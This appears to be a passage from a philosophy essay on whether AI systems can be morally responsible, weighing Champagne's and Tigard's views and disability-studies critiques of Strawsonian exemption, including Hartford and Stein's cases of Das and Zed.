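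Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, replied that people want to know who *really* is responsible. He describes a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for 20 years before officials found that she had no nursing degree. There was no evidence that she had done the job badly, but people were still disturbed that she wasn't a real nurse. He also asks readers to imagine that they are on holiday in China when the authorities accuse them of spying and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. An innocent tourist who says "I don't know" sounds just like a spy who is hiding something, but even if a billion people blamed the tourist, the tourist still wouldn't know where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks that robots likewise lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, whatever they say and however many people blame them.

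Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, answered that AI systems are too different in kind from us to have the same sorts of responsibility as people. But he maintained that our moral attitudes and practices come first and can adapt, so responsibility lies mainly in the moral community, which now contains artificial agents. He also pointed out that Champagne himself had said that someone a jury finds guilty is and was guilty, which suggests that the practice settles guilt.

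The tourist example is a weaker counterexample than it seems. The rules of chess determine how a bishop moves, but not whether you moved one. Similarly, a community's practices might determine that ignorance excuses people without determining who was ignorant. Tigard can therefore agree that the billion accusers are wrong by their own standards. The nurse example supports his view. She lacked a qualification that nurses need only because Quebec has rules about who may practise, so under different rules she might have been a real nurse.

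Champagne's better comparison is with gold. Fool's gold doesn't become gold if every jeweller agrees to sell it as gold. To decide whether responsibility is more like gold or more like nursing, we would need a community that knows all the relevant facts about something, has a settled practice of holding it responsible, and still seems to be making a mistake. Champagne mentions medieval European trials of inanimate objects. Villagers might know that a fallen beam has no mind and still put it on trial for killing a man. They would be mistaken to resent the beam, because resenting something involves seeing it as having shown ill will, and the beam has shown none. If they only burned it and declared the matter closed, they might be doing something odd, but they needn't have any false belief about the beam.

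The answer depends on what "holding responsible" includes. For accountability in Shoemaker's sense, Champagne is right that the facts about the agent come first, and no change of custom could make a machine a fitting target of resentment. But a community has considerable freedom to decide what to restrict, correct or ban, and what to call these sanctions. Tigard concedes that machines don't have the same sorts of responsibility as people, which suggests that he needs only the claim about sanctions.

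Champagne also predicts that human culture is unlikely to make room for artificial responsibility, because the demand for real responsibility is too old and too deep. The evidence so far is mixed. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports broad public support for AI systems having moral responsibilities such as acting fairly and respecting others. But according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people routinely leave AI systems out of the moral circle, though they express some concern for the systems' welfare. They also tend to see systems such as ChatGPT more as agents that can do right or wrong than as beings that others can wrong. People's attitudes may therefore be adapting as Tigard expects, but unevenly, since they expect machines to treat them well without thinking that they owe the machines much in return. Membership in Strawson's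 sense is mutual, so people seem to be treating machines more as servants than as fellow members.

Researchers could test the prediction more directly by asking whether people would resent a robot for lying to them if it were mentally and physically indistinguishable from a human. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) includes a study that described such robots to participants, but the study was about moral concern, not blame. If people withheld resentment only because the robot was manufactured, Champagne would be right about human psychology, but withholding it would look like a prejudice.

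### Exemption as exclusion

People have often used their moral practices to exclude each other, which is a further problem for the view that practices come first. The philosopher Michelle Ciurria raises this problem in *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion*. The "capacities criterion" is the assumption that only neurotypical human adults are responsible, or that they set the standard for everyone else. Ciurria reports that McGeer compares being responsible to being fashionable. The fashion world decides what is in fashion, and there is no further fact for it to get wrong. If responsibility works like that, someone whose whole society wrongly exempts her has no grounds for complaint, unless the society has misapplied its own standards. Ciurria credits this challenge to Jules Holroyd, who develops it in *The distortions of oppressive praise* (2024). Ciurria and Champagne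 have little else in common, but both need there to be facts about responsibility that a community can get wrong.

Ciurria does not regard Strawson's examples as a neutral description. Disabled people are more likely than others to be imprisoned or involuntarily hospitalized. Ciurria argues that such policies push them out of the community, while theories of exemption make it look as though their impairments keep them out. Tremain (2024), in *When Moral Responsibility Theory Met My Philosophy of Disability*, goes further and holds that theories of moral responsibility themselves produce and magnify injustice to disabled people. *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) says that conservatives tend to see disability as something to fear and control, that liberals tend to see it as an object of pity and treatment, and that both attitudes support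 a hierarchy.

Shoemaker came to share part of this worry. In 2022 he compared exemption to excluding people because of their race or sex, since exemption seems to deprive people of important human goods for morally irrelevant reasons. The comparison is strongest when people have the relevant capacities and others fail to notice. It is weaker when someone can't understand a demand, because that incapacity is relevant to whether the demand is fair, though not to whether the person deserves affection and respect.

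Exempting people also doesn't reliably spare them blame. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Ciurria's book describes a disagreement between Strawson and Ciurria. For Strawson, blaming people goes with taking them seriously, but Ciurria argues that members of marginalised groups tend to seem less rational to others and yet get more of the blame. The philosopher Sofia Jeppsson thinks this disagreement is deeper than Ciurria may realise.

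### Exempting oneself

Jeppsson's work starts from the exempt person's point of view. Tremain (2022) explains in *Dialogues on Disability* that Jeppsson draws heavily on personal experience of what Jeppsson calls madness. *Exemption, Self-Exemption, and Compassionate Self-Excuse* argues that it is ethically problematic to see other people as things to manage, and that consistently seeing oneself this way is "downright unsustainable". For example, a woman who hears threatening voices still has to decide whether to go to work. She can't decide by predicting what a patient with her diagnosis will do, because what she does depends on her decision.

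Jeppsson recommends that people in this position appreciate how hard things are for them and excuse themselves with compassion. Unlike total exemption, this leaves room for nuance and improvement. Jeppsson adds that many mad actions are justified, so they need neither an excuse nor an exemption. For instance, if you had good reason to think someone was following you, it would make sense to take a different route home.

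Hartford and Stein offer the best defence of Strawson against these criticisms in *Mental illness, exemption & moral exclusion* (2024). They argue that his framework can excuse a great deal on grounds of mental illness without giving up equal relationships. They imagine Das, who is terrified of the dark. Her little brother is very ill, and her mother asks her to cross a field at night to fetch his medicine. She sets out but turns back. She could have gone on, and would have run across the field to escape an attacker, but her failure doesn't show that she didn't care about her brother. She does care about him, so her family can go on expecting her to.

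Another brother, Zed, isn't afraid of the dark but refuses to go because he feels only irritation at the sick boy. It may be hard for him to help, perhaps because of a personality disorder, but the difficulty *is* his lack of concern. Hartford and Stein say that his family must either blame him or stop expecting concern from him, which means no longer treating him as an equal in that respect. They think this loss of equal standing is sometimes justified and comes in degrees. They also insist on asking which of these dynamics is present in each case, since no diagnosis settles it.

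This answers much of the disability critique, because many people with mental illnesses are more like Das than like Zed. But people like Zed still face exclusion, as Hartford and Stein accept.

The distinction also rules out many of the human cases proposed as models for machines. Das's excuse works because she cares about her brother and her fear gets in the way. Suppose a conversation gets so long that Claude loses track of an instruction to keep some files and deletes them. The length is an obstacle, but it excuses Claude as fear excuses Das only if it blocked some concern Claude had for the files' owner. Without evidence of such concern, we can't use most cases of mental illness to decide how to treat Claude. At most, a machine might resemble the smaller number of people whose difficulty lies in their concern for others.

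### Comparing capacities without ranking people

Even an accurate comparison could harm the people AI is compared to. Ciurria cites Licia Carlson, who considers it offensive to treat intellectual disability as a "marginal case" of personhood, and the phrase "marginal agent" is open to a similar complaint. Ciurria also cites Virgil Murthy, a philosopher who identifies as an addict, who objects that theorists turn addicts into case studies and objects of curiosity. Using a diagnosis to explain software adds to this problem, because the people with the diagnosis are no longer even the subject.

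Research on robots gives some reason to take the risk seriously. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) criticises influential autism research for concluding that certain animals have stronger social skills than autistic children and are therefore "more human" in that respect. It finds a similar idea in studies of how autistic people interact with robots. Most of the 76 studies that used humanlike robots cast the robot as a mentor to autistic users, which suggests that a machine can teach them to be more human. Only 13.9 percent of studies used robots that didn't look human, although autistic children prefer them. These findings show how easily a comparison of one skill turns into a ranking of whole beings, though they don't show that a philosophical analogy does similar damage.

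Comparing capacities rather than groups of people avoids the ranking. Saying "AI systems are like psychopaths" can lead readers to place both on a scale. It is more careful to say that if accountability requires being moved by other people's pain, then something that recognises pain without being moved by it is not accountable. This claim names no group, anyone can check whether a given machine meets the condition, and it has no bearing on anyone's worth. Bagnoli points out that even people toward whom we rightly take the objective stance have a moral status we must respect, and that we can wrong them. A man with dementia and a chatbot might both be unable to explain a decision, but mocking the man for it can humiliate him.

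Ciurria would object that this is still a capacities criterion, and favours making responsibility depend on relationships instead. On some Indigenous views, for example, people and salmon have responsibilities to each other because people look after the salmon's habitat and the salmon provide food. However, a relational view doesn't obviously distinguish machines from disabled people. People also become attached to companion chatbots, so if relationships are enough, the chatbots may qualify too. Eva Feder Kittay's version, which Ciurria also discusses, bases personhood on interdependence, vulnerability and emotional ties. It probably excludes present-day chatbots because they don't seem to be vulnerable in the relevant way. But whether something is vulnerable depends on what it is like, so this version still places a condition on the individual.

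Leaving people out also has a drawback. Philosophers can invent an agent with any mixture of capacities, as Watson did with Psychlops, but they then have only their own intuitions about how to respond to it. Real cases show that a person can have some capacities without others, and how friends and relatives respond. The kind woman with advanced dementia is worth discussing because her visitors know her and still admire her.

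Anyone who uses such cases should therefore check them against what the people concerned say about themselves. Ciurria asks why philosophers keep speculating about "schizophrenics" when they could ask them. Shoemaker's change of mind about autism shows the risk of not checking. If someone had argued in 2015 that a machine could be answerable but not accountable, "like an autistic person", they would have repeated a mistake about autistic people and used it to support a conclusion about machines.

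Kennett argues in *Striving to Make Sense*, a commentary on Jeppsson, that we owe it to people with psychosis to assume that what they say is intelligible, even when it sounds strange. We have no such duty to a language model. Its words usually sound intelligible, and we risk assuming too quickly that someone means them.
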